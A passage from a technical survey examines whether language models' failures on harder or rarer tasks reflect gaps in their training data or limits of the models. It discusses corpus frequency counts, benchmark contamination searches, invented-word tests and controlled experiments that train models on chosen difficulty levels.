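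In two sorting tasks, GPT-4's accuracy differed more between the two orders when the phrases naming them differed more in frequency. The phrase "in alphabetical order" is about 150 times as common in C4 as "in reverse alphabetical order", and GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly in the first order and 32% in the second. For numbers, "in descending order" is only about 1.5 times as common as "in ascending order", and GPT-4 scored 80% and 82%. However, people often alphabetise a list without mentioning it, so phrase counts are an imperfect measure of how often the data contain each kind of sorting.

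### Counting a difficulty level

The same steps work for difficulty levels. For chains of eight additions modulo 7, a tester could search program code for lines that contain "%7" and eight plus signs. This search would also find some web addresses that use "%7E" for a tilde.

Suppose the search returns 12,000 matches, and the tester reads a random 200 of them and finds 30 real chains. The corrected count is 15% of 12,000, or about 1,800, with a 95% range of roughly 1,200 to 2,400. To estimate what the search misses, the tester can collect 100 real chains from other sources and check how many the pattern matches. If it matches 60, the estimate rises to about 3,000. Repeating this for every level from one to eight shows how quickly coverage declines. The comparison between levels is more reliable than any single count if the search misses a similar share at each level.

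Counting worked examples can miss some relevant training data. For instance, a short program that adds a list of numbers modulo 7 in a loop shows how to add a list of any length, but it contains no worked examples. A search for worked examples with eight additions could therefore find none, even if the method appears many times in the data.

*Infini-gram mini* (2025) presents an index that makes exact searches of internet-scale text practical and can also retrieve the matching documents. In a search for benchmark questions, some matches contained both the question and the answer, some contained only the question, and some were false positives. Some matches came from blogs and papers that quoted a question as an example. A tester who sees only the total number of matches cannot distinguish these cases.

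### Task-grams

Choosing signatures by hand is slow and partly arbitrary. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, derive them automatically from solved examples. Their method pairs every n-gram (a run of n consecutive words or tokens) in a question with every n-gram in the correct answer. It keeps the pairs that a separate model rates as close in meaning, unless the two n-grams are identical. In translation, for example, these are mostly phrases and their translations. The list of pairs is called the task-gram table.

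They then count how many documents in the pretraining corpus contain both halves of a pair. If a is the n-gram from the question and b the one from the answer, the corpus gives the estimate

P(b | a) = C(a, b) / C(a)

where C(a, b) is the number of times the two occur in the same document and C(a) is the number of times a occurs. If a occurred 1,000 times and b accompanied it 800 times, the estimate would be 0.8. Wang and colleagues compare these estimates with the probabilities that the language model itself gives to b. They call the rank correlation between the two "distributional memorization". A high value means that the model finds an answer likely when its training text often put the answer near the question.

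They applied this to Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and found different patterns for different tasks:

| Task | Does performance rise with the count? | Do the model's probabilities follow the corpus? |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | Yes | Yes, with correlations above 0.35, and more closely in larger models |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | Yes, unevenly | Yes, more for knowledge than for reasoning, and less closely in larger models |
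| Translation | Yes | No significant correlation |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | Yes, unevenly | No significant correlation |

The rise in performance appeared only in models above about 410 million parameters. Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of GSM8K problems, so Wang and colleagues measured how closely the models' written reasoning resembled the correct solution. The GSM8K result is therefore weak evidence about what allows a model to solve such problems.

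For factual questions, a low count makes a coverage gap a likely explanation of a failure. The lack of correlation for mathematics is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning depends more on generalisation than on memorisation, but pairs of phrases show a problem's topic without showing how many steps it takes. A corpus with many two-step problems and almost no eight-step ones might have the same task-gram counts as a corpus with many of both. Wang and colleagues also point out that performance can rise with the count because of better generalisation, since more relevant data may teach a skill as well as particular answers.

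*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured a related correlation throughout Pythia's training. The correlation levelled off or fell slightly late in training while accuracy on TriviaQA kept rising, so matching short phrases from the corpus cannot explain all of the models' success, even on factual questions. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied corpus counts to each token of a model's written reasoning. It attributed up to 67% of wrong tokens to memorised associations with the immediately preceding words, and found that models relied more on memorisation in complex or rare cases.

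### When frequency and the right answer go together

Even an accurate count can be misleading if the more frequent answer is usually correct. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. The pretraining corpus of OLMo-2 mentions France about 211 million times and Brazil about 67 million times, so a model that chose the more frequently mentioned name would get this question wrong. But larger countries generally have more mentions (the correlation is 0.62 on logarithmic scales), so a model could do fairly well without comparing areas.

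To separate these strategies, Chan and colleagues counted every mention of each country up to a given point in training, including variants such as "U.S.A." and "the U.S.". They tested how well the model's choice was predicted by which country it had seen more often, which came first in the question, and which was larger. They asked each question in both orders to isolate any preference for the first or last name. In OLMo-2 models, frequency tended to predict the choices early in training, then position, and finally the correct answer, although some models and tasks skipped a phase.

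They also trained small models on set amounts of task data. The models learned to compare countries when this data made up 0.1% of the training text, but not when it made up 0.01%. Task data can therefore occur many times in a corpus and still be too rare for a model to learn from, so a count well above zero does not rule out a coverage gap.

### Replacing familiar words with invented ones

Not knowing what the pretraining data contained can also lead researchers to overestimate how well a model generalises. To prevent this, Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022) replaced the withheld words in COGS, such as "hedgehog", with invented strings such as "bahufowu" and searched C4, T5's pretraining corpus, to confirm that the strings were absent. T5's accuracy on the generalisation test fell from 83% to between 64% and 69%.

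Much of this drop may come from the unfamiliarity of the invented words, rather than from T5's earlier exposure to the withheld combinations. In one of their controls, the invented words stayed in familiar positions in new sentences, and accuracy was 70–78%, compared with 97% for the real words. When the words moved to new positions, accuracy was 74–80%, compared with 96%. T5 therefore had about as much trouble with an invented word in a familiar position as in a new one.

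A second version replaced each withheld word with a new token whose embedding (the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model) pretraining had never adjusted, which guarantees that the word is new to the model. T5's accuracy fell to between 6% and 32%, and moving the words to new positions now reduced accuracy well beyond the effect of the new tokens alone. But a smaller T5 scored 75% without pretraining and only 28% with full pretraining. The new tokens apparently lower the accuracy of pretrained models in particular, so this version can underestimate how well a model would do in ordinary use.

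Sun and colleagues extended the invented-string test to the "turn left" split of SCAN and to GeoQuery, a set of questions written by people. Pretrained models' scores fell sharply while the scores of models trained from scratch did not, as one would expect if familiarity from pretraining had raised the original scores.

Invented words are useful for testing closed models because a long random string is very unlikely to occur in any corpus. In the chain of additions, a tester could replace the seven digits with seven invented words and give the full addition table in the prompt, so that the model could not rely on remembered sums. The model may still have seen many chains of the same length in other notation. Because the new notation makes every level harder, the fair comparison is between short and long chains in that notation, not between invented words and digits.

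### Traces of the data in a model's answers

Without access to the corpus, a tester can compare equally difficult versions of a task that probably differ in how often they appear in it. Pig Latin suits this comparison because its variants all move a word's first consonants to the end and add "ay", and differ only in how they treat words that begin with a vowel. McCoy and colleagues found 68 mentions in the Pile of the variant that adds "way" to such words, 46 of "ay", 26 of "yay" and 8 of "hay". GPT-4's accuracy at writing these variants ranged from 23% to 42% and increased with frequency. The researchers also invented a version with the ending "uv", which GPT-4 got right 13% of the time, compared with 39% for ordinary Pig Latin. GPT-4 had almost certainly never seen this version, so its absence from the training data lowered accuracy but did not make success impossible.

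The probability of the correct answer also matters. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages with a shift of 13 when the original was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. The procedure is the same in both cases. McCoy and colleagues explain the difference with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) · P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how likely that answer is as a piece of text. If a model decoded perfectly, only one candidate would remain and the second factor would not matter. When a model is unsure about some letters, the second factor shifts its answer towards a more ordinary sentence. In one case GPT-4 changed "functions" to "conflicts".

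McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of these tests in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, using o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. The frequency of the task mattered much less than for earlier models. On the original tests, o1-preview did about equally well on common and rare versions, but its scores were often too high to leave much room for a difference. It still sorted words better in alphabetical than in reverse alphabetical order when they all began with "i", and decoded a shift of 13 better than a shift of 12 when the messages were less likely.

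o1's accuracy barely differed between two tasks, but the number of reasoning tokens it used did. It got 100% right when it formed words from the first letters of a list of words. With the second letters, a much rarer task, it got 99.9% right but used far more tokens. Testers can often see the token count even when a company hides the reasoning itself.

*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) introduces a shift cipher benchmark that varies both the shift and the text, using English words and random nonsense. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) reviews earlier findings that Llama 3.1 405B, like GPT-4, does worse on uncommon shifts. It finds that prompts containing an explicit strategy help most on those shifts, possibly because the strategy explains how to continue from the end of the alphabet to the beginning. A better prompt therefore removed part of the weakness without any new training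 data. This means that a link between accuracy and frequency can show where a model needs more help, but not that the model lacks the ability.

This kind of evidence is also less specific than a corpus search. It suggests that a model was trained more on one version of a task than on another, but not how much more or at which stage of training. Some comparisons also isolate the effect of frequency better than others. Picking out second letters may be harder than picking out first letters for reasons unrelated to frequency, while shifting letters by 2 is hardly harder than shifting them by 13.

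### Counting parts or combinations

Studies of models that match images with text help show whether a tester should count primitives or combinations. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP models on images of objects that never occurred together in the pretraining data, although each occurred separately. The models found the right image for a caption about as often for these combinations as for known ones. The models' success depended on the geometric mean of the objects' frequencies, which a rare object lowers a great deal. For example, if one object occurred a million times and another 100 times, the mean would be 10,000. The paper also cites an earlier finding that CLIP needs exponentially more data on a concept for linear gains in performance.

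In this task, the models did well on combinations with a count of zero, so the counts of the parts were the better guide. This may not hold for chains of reasoning. A system can find a picture of a dog and a piano by looking for each object separately, but it cannot solve a chain of additions without carrying each result to the next step. Even CLIP was less accurate on unseen pairings in the synthetic test by Peng and colleagues.

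### What searches miss

String searches overlook passages with the same content in different words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for such passages in the training data of Olmo 3, which is published. They used an embedding model to find training items close in meaning to each benchmark problem, then asked a language model whether solving the training item would be enough to solve the benchmark problem. They searched all of the post-training data but only a 1% sample of the pretraining data.

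They found at least one such equivalent for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a set from the programming-contest site CodeForces. The filters that developers normally use to remove test questions look mostly for matching strings, and none of the filters tested would have removed more than 6.5% of the equivalents. The search by meaning also missed some: when people checked a sample, they found that the first model had overlooked 30% of the CodeForces cases in which the training item was a more general version of the test problem.

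They also found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have an equivalent in the training data. For ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic grid puzzles, most of the close matches that were not duplicates were far simpler than the test puzzles. In both cases, the training data seems to cover harder problems less well, so lower accuracy on them could reflect gaps in the data as well as limits of the model.

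A search of the pretraining data alone can miss test items that a model saw in post-training. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data, an error that its developers have since corrected. Developers rarely publish post-training data, and even open releases can be difficult to check. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, acknowledges that its search for runs of eight matching tokens cannot find paraphrased or translated benchmark items. Its contamination figures also exclude the reasoning data from supervised fine-tuning, because the developers had not finished cleaning those data.

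Even if better searches made the counts more accurate, a correlation between counts and accuracy would not show that adding examples of a rare task would improve accuracy on that task. Common tasks may also be simpler, have better explanations online or resemble many other tasks. Experiments that control how many examples of a task are in the training data can test whether adding more improves accuracy.

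### What a count of zero can support

A count of zero is weaker evidence of a gap in the training data when the search is more likely to miss relevant examples. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that the training data cover chains of eight additions. If a search would find such coverage 90% of the time, a count of zero lowers the probability to about 9%. If the search would find it only 30% of the time, because most examples are paraphrased or in code, the probability falls only to about 41%.

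Sampling adds more uncertainty. If a corpus contained 300 relevant documents, a random 1% sample would miss all of them about one time in 20. Spiesberger and colleagues found no equivalents of problems from MuSR, another reasoning benchmark, in their 1% sample of the pretraining data. The full corpus could still contain up to about 300 equivalents, or more if the search overlooked some.

| Result of the search | What it supports | What remains possible |
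|---|---|---|
| No exact matches in a proxy corpus | That wording is rare in text of this kind | The model's own data contain it, or contain the same task in other words |
| No equivalents in a sample of the model's own pretraining data | The level is rare in pretraining | A few hundred examples, or many in post-training |
| No matches by wording or meaning in all the model's training data | A coverage gap | Programs or explanations that teach the level without an example of it |
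| Many verified matches in the model's own data | The data cover the level | There are still too few examples for the model to learn from |

A failure is weaker evidence of a model limit when the count of relevant pretraining examples is zero, even if that count is reliable. To show a limit, researchers need a high count at the level where the model fails, and should worry most about false matches that inflate it. To attribute the failure to a coverage gap, they need a low count and should worry most about examples the search missed.

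## Training models on known difficulty levels

The most direct way to test whether a gap in the training data causes a failure is to train a model from scratch on a fixed range of difficulty levels, test it above that range, and then add the missing levels to see whether the failure goes away. Lake and Baroni did this with SCAN, and newer studies do it with transformers that go through both pretraining and post-training. These experiments identify causes better than tests of commercial models do, but the models are small and most learn a single artificial task.

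### Arithmetic problems with up to 20 operations

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, generated arithmetic word problems from dependency graphs, which work like the computation graphs of Dziri and colleagues. For example, a zoo might have 3 lions, twice as many elephants as lions, and 4 more zebras than elephants. The difficulty level is the number of operations needed to find the answer, so finding the number of zebras (10) has a difficulty of two. A program can generate graphs of any size and word the same graph as a story about a zoo, a school or a film festival.

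They trained a transformer with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of these problems and their worked solutions. All the problems had 2 to 10 operations, and half had 8 to 10. An answer counted as correct only if every step and the final result were right, which excludes lucky guesses. The main measure was pass@128, which allows 128 attempts per problem.

| Operations | In pretraining? | pass@128 after pretraining | Effect of reinforcement learning on problems with 11–14 operations |
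|---|---|---|---|
| 2–10 | Yes | Close to 100% | No change, but more correct first attempts |
| 11–14 | No | Above zero | Higher |
| 15–20 | No | Close to zero | Higher |

Zhang and colleagues chose the boundaries at 11 and 15 to match the model's results, so another model would have different ones.

A model that solved a problem in only 1% of its attempts would have a 72% chance of at least one success in 128, so a pass@128 close to zero implies a success rate far below 1%. Accumulated errors are unlikely to explain the whole failure. If only 5% of attempts at a ten-operation problem succeed, pass@128 is already 99.9%. If a 20-operation problem were simply two such problems in a row, 0.25% of attempts would succeed, and pass@128 would be about 27%. The actual result was much lower, which suggests that the model's method itself broke down on longer problems.

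After reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, the network nevertheless solved some with 15 to 20, which it had never trained on. The limit of 1,024 tokens per answer stayed the same, so it cannot explain all the earlier failures either.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of pretraining problems from the top of the range between about 0.1% and 50%, then applied the same reinforcement learning. A larger share consistently improved results before and after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning helped most when these problems made up 20% of pretraining, raising pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 points. The model made little progress during reinforcement learning when pretraining included almost none of these problems, and it had less left to gain when pretraining included many.

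### When reinforcement learning extended the range

The effect of reinforcement learning depended on the difficulty of the training problems. Zhang and colleagues compared four difficulty ranges, with about 200,000 problems in each run. Problems with 7 to 10 operations, which the model could already solve, made it more reliable but did not let it solve new ones. Problems with 17 to 20 operations produced almost no progress. Problems with 11 to 14 operations worked best and raised pass@128 on harder problems by up to 42 points.

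The model has to produce correct answers before this kind of training can reward them. It writes several answers to each problem, and training makes the better ones more likely. With six answers per problem and a success rate of 1 in 128, about 4.6% of problems yield at least one correct answer. With a success rate of 1 in 10,000, only 0.06% do, so the model has almost nothing to learn from.

*Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) gives a theoretical version of this argument. If a model solves a stretch of B steps with probability p, and a problem has T steps, the chance of solving every stretch is roughly

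p^(T/B)

With p at 50% and ten stretches, that is about one in 1,000. The paper calls ordinary reinforcement learning at the full length "hopeless" for a model that is competent only at short lengths.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, found a similar dependence on pretraining in a different task. They pretrained a transformer on chains of steps that rewrite strings of symbols, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. The model learned to solve problems that the pretrained model had rarely solved, even when given many more attempts. This depended on whether pretraining had organised the single steps into procedures that reinforcement learning could shorten and combine, and not only on whether the model had seen those steps.

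In both studies, reinforcement learning extended what the model could do. Researchers still dispute how often this happens with existing large models, whose pretraining data they do not know.

### Why 1% of a new context was enough

The same arithmetic can also appear in an unfamiliar story. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues pretrained models mostly on zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations, plus a small share of school problems with only two. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on an equal mix of zoo and school problems at every difficulty level.

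Reinforcement learning failed to teach the model to solve school problems when they made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining. When they made up 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points. The model had already learned long calculations from the zoo problems, but it needed enough practice with the wording of school problems to get some answers right, which reinforcement learning could then build on.

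The 0.1% share is still 10 million tokens, or 50,000 problems at 200 tokens each. As in Chan and colleagues' experiment with country sizes, there were many examples, but they made up too little of the training data for the model to benefit.

Two further experiments show that 1% is not a general threshold. When two-operation school problems made up 1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning still had little effect on school problems if they made up at most 1% of the reinforcement learning data. Raising that share to 10% improved pass@128 by more than 76 points. But 0.1% in pretraining was enough for substantial transfer when the school problems covered all levels from 2 to 20, even if reinforcement learning included none. How much exposure a model needs therefore depends on which levels the examples cover and on what later training adds.

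### New maps and longer paths

Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, compared how well models generalize to new maps and to longer paths. They trained eight-layer transformers to find shortest paths on grid maps with some connections blocked. They first pretrained the model on 10 million random walks across all the maps, including those reserved for testing, so that it could learn which points were neighbours. After pretraining, it wrote valid paths but no shortest ones. They then fine-tuned it on shortest paths of up to 20 steps on one map of 2,000 points. The model received two points and had to write the directions without reasoning first.

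The model found more than 90% of shortest paths on new maps when the paths were no longer than those used for fine-tuning. On longer paths, accuracy fell sharply on both new and familiar maps. Lack of practice with long outputs is unlikely to explain the drop, because the random walks in pretraining had been much longer than any of the fine-tuning paths.

Tong and colleagues split each long path into two halves of at most 20 steps and tested the halves separately. If L means that the full path is correct and H that both halves are correct, then

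P(L) = P(L | H) · P(H) + P(L and not H)

| Result | Paths of 21–30 steps | Paths of 31–40 steps |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full path correct | 77.4% | 53.0% |
| A single half correct | 92.0% | 89.3% |
| Both halves correct | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Full path correct when both halves are | 81.1% | 58.9% |

Most of the decline is in the last row. If the model had only become worse at solving the halves, its accuracy on the longest paths would have been about 73% instead of 53%. Tong and colleagues call the remaining problem "recursive instability", meaning that the model can solve both halves but becomes unreliable when it has to apply the same method for longer.

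The term describes the failure without explaining its mechanism. The comparison also makes the halves somewhat easier, because splitting a path gives the model a point on the shortest route that it would otherwise have to find itself. Some of the drop could therefore come from having to choose a route over a longer distance, rather than from joining two routes the model can already find.

Tong and colleagues largely fixed the failure on 30-step paths by adding examples of 32 and 34 steps, which made up about 1% of the training data and raised accuracy to nearly 90%. Examples of 22 and 24 steps helped little, even at 12% of the data, and examples of 80 steps made results worse. The architecture could therefore handle 30 steps, but the model had not extrapolated to them from 20. The improved score is not evidence of extrapolation, because the added examples brought 30 steps within the training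 range.

In this study, Tong and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the same short paths they had used for fine-tuning, and it did not solve the problem. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning on familiar levels did not extend the range. Choosing the shortest path from ten attempts improved accuracy, but accuracy still declined with length.

Written reasoning might reduce the problem. *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) used maps of up to six by six squares to train models that process both images and text. Longer solutions remained difficult, but accuracy on them improved considerably when the models wrote out their steps. Tong and colleagues' result applies to direct answers, and a model that can plan before answering may extrapolate further.

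### Arithmetic without zero

A training set can also cover the right number of steps but lack a primitive. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) tested whether a model could handle zero after learning arithmetic from problems that did not use it. They pretrained a GPT-2-sized model (124 million parameters) on web text with digits and mathematical symbols removed, then trained it on 10,000 additions and subtractions of two to four single-digit numbers.

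The training problems never contained zero as a number. The symbol 0 appeared only as the last digit of larger answers, as in 5 + 5 = 10. The test problems either contained zero, as in 2 + 6 + 0, or had zero as the answer, as in 3 − 3.

None of the models learned to solve these problems, with or without language pretraining. Zeng and colleagues call this zero-shot generalisation, in the older sense that Lake and Baroni used. Adding problems with zero to the training data then made a large difference:

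| Training problems with zero | Accuracy of the pretrained model on problems with zero |
|---:|---|
| 0 | No sign of generalisation |
| 64 | Above 60% |
| 1,024 | Above 90% |

These examples were in the training data, not the prompt. To reach the same accuracy, a model with language pretraining needed 48.5% fewer of them on average than a model without it (95% confidence interval 41% to 56%).

The quick improvement shows that the models can represent zero. It is less clear that they should have learned its role from the original training data. That data included the symbol as a placeholder, and problems such as 3 − 3 + 5 could teach that equal numbers cancel, but no example connected the symbol with that result. The task resembles the ambiguous ones that Jabbar and colleagues distinguish from fair ones, so the failure is weak evidence of a general inability to discover concepts.

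Zeng and colleagues also left out each of the other digits in turn. The model did better on the middle digits and worst on 0 and 9. In base 8, it did worst on 0 and 7. The researchers suggest that a model can place a missing digit between its neighbours more easily than beyond the end of the range. Carrying may add to the difficulty of 9 and 7, since they are the largest digits in their number systems.

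### Why hard examples alone may not be enough

So far, the remedy for a coverage gap has been to add examples at or near the missing level. Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* that this remedy can fail if the data contain no easier examples.

The task combines facts in the input with facts the model must have learned. For example, a prompt might state that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, then ask on what day John plays. To answer, the model has to know that a quarterback plays football.

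In the mathematical version, there are N elements and 2k permutations, each of which rearranges the elements. The input gives k permutations, σ₁ to σₖ, and a starting element x. The other k permutations, π₁ to πₖ, stay the same across examples but never appear in the input, so the model must learn them. The correct answer is

f(σ, x) = (σₖ ∘ πₖ ∘ … ∘ σ₁ ∘ π₁)(x)

where the model applies the permutations from right to left. The number k is the difficulty level.

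When k is a power of two, a transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers can represent the solution. For k = 16, five layers are enough. The question is whether training finds that solution, and the answer depends on the data:

- With examples at level k only, a broad class of learning algorithms needs N^Ω(k) queries, or measurements with an error no larger than N^−Ω(k). Here Ω(k) means a quantity that grows at least in proportion to k. By a standard approximation, either the number of examples or the computing time must then grow exponentially with k.
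- With examples at levels 1, 2, 4 and so on up to k, gradient descent can learn the task from a number of examples on the order of k⁴N⁶, ignoring logarithmic factors. Presenting the levels in order works, and so does mixing them from the start.

Doubling k squares the exponential quantity but multiplies k⁴N⁶ by only 16. The easier examples help because each layer builds on the one before. The first layer learns single steps, the second joins two steps into a pair, and the third joins two pairs. Until a layer has learned its part, later layers receive almost no useful signal. The model therefore learns the levels in order when trained on a mixture of them, even if nobody sorts the examples.

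The exponential lower bound applies to "statistical query" algorithms, which learn from approximate averages over the data. Researchers often use these algorithms to model gradient descent, but the correspondence is not exact. The positive result requires a simplified transformer with only attention layers, one attention head per layer, and some weights fixed in advance to suit the task. It also assumes uniformly random input permutations, a special initialization, and very large training steps. It covers a version of the task where the chain may start at any position.

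Wang and colleagues also tested a standard transformer without these restrictions. It learned to compose four pairs of permutations from 100,000 examples at levels 1, 2 and 4, but failed when trained only on level 4. The experiment supports the theorem at a small scale, with k = 4.

The theorem concerns examples that contain only final answers. Worked solutions can supply easier steps within a hard example, as they do in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues discuss earlier work on parity in which training on intermediate results removed a similar exponential training requirement. A shortage of easy examples should therefore matter most when the data contain answers without working.

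### Missing hard levels and missing intermediate levels

If the training data stop at chains of four additions and the model fails at eight, the hard level is missing. If the data contain single additions and chains of eight but nothing in between, the intermediate levels are missing. In either case, adding the missing levels may fix the failure.

The experiments do not support a general rule that training on intermediate levels is enough. Tong and colleagues found that training on examples of 22 and 24 steps barely improved results at 30 steps, while Zhang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on 11 to 14 operations improved results at 15 to 20. The studies differ in task, training method and use of written steps, so it is unclear which difference explains the contrasting results.

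The model can also create its own examples of intermediate levels. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) trains models on their own solutions to progressively harder problems. In mazes with 30 points, the researchers gradually lengthened the path. Filtering the model's solutions before training made the data more accurate and improved generalisation. Without filtering, a model may learn its own mistakes at one level and carry them to the next.

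For the chain of modular additions, a researcher could train identical models on different mixtures and test them all on new chains of eight:

| Chain lengths in training | What success at eight supports | What failure at eight supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | The model extrapolates to eight | The model does not extrapolate from these data |
| 8 only | The model can learn the level directly | Hard examples alone are not enough for this model |
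| 1 to 4, and 8 | The model can learn eight without levels 5 to 7 | The missing intermediate levels may matter |
| 1 to 8 | The model can learn the level when the data cover it | A limit of this model or training method |

The mixtures should contain the same total number of examples, and the researcher should repeat each run with several random seeds. The most informative comparison is between mixtures. If the model fails after training on levels 1 to 4 but succeeds after training on levels 1 to 8, the missing levels caused the failure. If it fails in both cases, a larger model or longer training might still succeed.

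Chains of eight can be common in an existing model's training data while shorter chains are rare, so their frequency alone does not establish good coverage. To attribute a failure to a model limit, a tester also needs evidence about the levels below the one tested. That evidence may still not show which combinations the data contain at each level.

### What broad pretraining may add

A small model trained only on arithmetic problems or grid maps cannot use methods from other subjects, so it may fail where a large model with the same gap in its data would succeed. The large model may have seen long procedures in program code, recipes and mathematical proofs, which could help it extrapolate from short examples of a task to longer ones.

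There is some evidence for this. Language pretraining halved the number of examples with zero that models needed, although the pretraining text contained no written arithmetic. In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026) trained small models on versions of Apple's four puzzles at sizes 1 to 7 and tested them at sizes 8 to 10. After fine-tuning, a pretrained T5 model with 60 million parameters solved 97% of new Blocks World puzzles at sizes 1 to 7 and 81% at sizes 8 to 10. Pretraining accounted for all of its success at sizes 1 to 7.

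Pretraining did not help with River Crossing, where every model scored zero even at the sizes it had trained on. In Tower of Hanoi, the best model solved only one of nine new puzzles at sizes seen in training, and that puzzle needed a single move. The models had not learned the easier levels, so these scores are not evidence of poor extrapolation. The Tower of Hanoi data contained only 42 puzzles at the training sizes, so a lack of examples may also have contributed to the low score.

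Larger models do not always benefit either. Zeng and colleagues repeated the test with zero on two open one-billion-parameter models, and both failed. Because these models had been pretrained on ordinary arithmetic, the researchers replaced the digits and symbols with new tokens to keep that training from helping. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky's experiment with COGS suggests that new tokens can themselves lower pretrained models' scores, so the two failures are weak evidence about how such models would handle a missing concept in familiar notation.

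Seeing more information can also make it easier for a model to learn a wrong rule. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) compares models that see a whole chain of reasoning with models that see only the current subproblem. With enough data, both do well on familiar problems. On problems outside the training domain, models that see the whole chain can do worse because the extra information allows a simple rule that fits the training data but not the new problems.

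The amounts of data in these experiments do not apply to large models. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 1% of pretraining was 100 million tokens of a corpus that contained only arithmetic problems. In a web corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 1% would be 100 billion tokens, ten times the study's entire pretraining set. A large model might need a much smaller share, or it might need more examples to offset the other material in its corpus.

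## Which combinations of skills the data must show

A model may fail a test even if its training set includes every primitive and difficulty level that the test uses. The experiments with known difficulty levels mainly varied the number of steps in the training problems. Which primitives occur together also matters, because a model has to learn from these combinations how to handle the ones it has not seen.

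### Swapping fragments that behave alike

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, define pattern matching exactly enough to predict where it should fail. In their simplest task, the input is three symbols. The first step turns two of them into a hidden result, and the second step combines this result with the third symbol:

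answer = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃)

The model receives only the symbols and the answer. A fragment's context is the rest of the input. Two fragments are functionally equivalent if they share enough contexts in the training data and always lead to the same answer in those contexts. The coverage of a training set is the set of inputs reachable from it, which includes its own inputs and any input that swapping equivalent fragments can turn into one of them.

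In this invented example, each fragment combines a colour and a shape. A red circle, a blue square and a green star all have the same hidden result, but the learner doesn't know that they share it.

| Input | Answer | In the training data? | Reachable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle, 1 | M | Yes | Yes |
| Blue square, 1 | M | Yes | Yes |
| Red circle, 2 | T | Yes | Yes |
| Green star, 3 | K | Yes | Yes |
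| Blue square, 2 | T | No | Yes, by swapping in red circle |
| Green star, 2 | T | No | No |

Red circle and blue square give the same answer with 1, so a learner can infer that they will also do so with 2. Green star shares no context with either of them, so the data gives no reason to think it behaves the same way. Yet both steps needed for the last row occur in training, since green star produces its hidden result in the fourth row and that result is combined with 2 in the third. Knowing every primitive is therefore not enough here. Adding one example, green star with 1, would make it possible to infer the last row.

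Chang and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on tasks of this kind with 50 symbols. They filled the tables for both steps at random so the models could not rely on arithmetic or other regularities. With 5,000 training examples, every test input that combined familiar steps was reachable through at least one shared context, but one shared context was too few in practice. In a run with 10,000 examples, the model learned inputs with many shared contexts much faster than those with few. Its accuracy on unreachable inputs stayed at chance, about 2%, however long it trained. A combination can therefore be in-distribution in the usual sense but too rare for the model to learn.

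### How the need for data grows

Chang and colleagues also prove how much data the two-step task requires. Let n be the number of symbols and s the number of shared contexts a learner needs before it treats two fragments as equivalent. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of training examples must grow as n^c, where

c = 2.5 − 0.5/s

The exponent is 2.25 for two shared contexts and approaches 2.5 for many. In the experiments it was 2.26, and it was higher for three steps:

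| Task | Measured exponent | Increase in data when the number of symbols doubles |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two steps | 2.26 | 4.8 times |
| Three steps | 2.58 | 6.0 times |
| Three steps, written out | 1.76 | 3.4 times |

The exponents stayed about the same for models with 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters, so a larger model did not reduce the need for data.

Written-out steps did reduce it. When the training examples include the hidden results, the model can learn directly that green star and red circle have the same result. Each step becomes a separate lookup, and the exponents for two, three and five steps become nearly equal.

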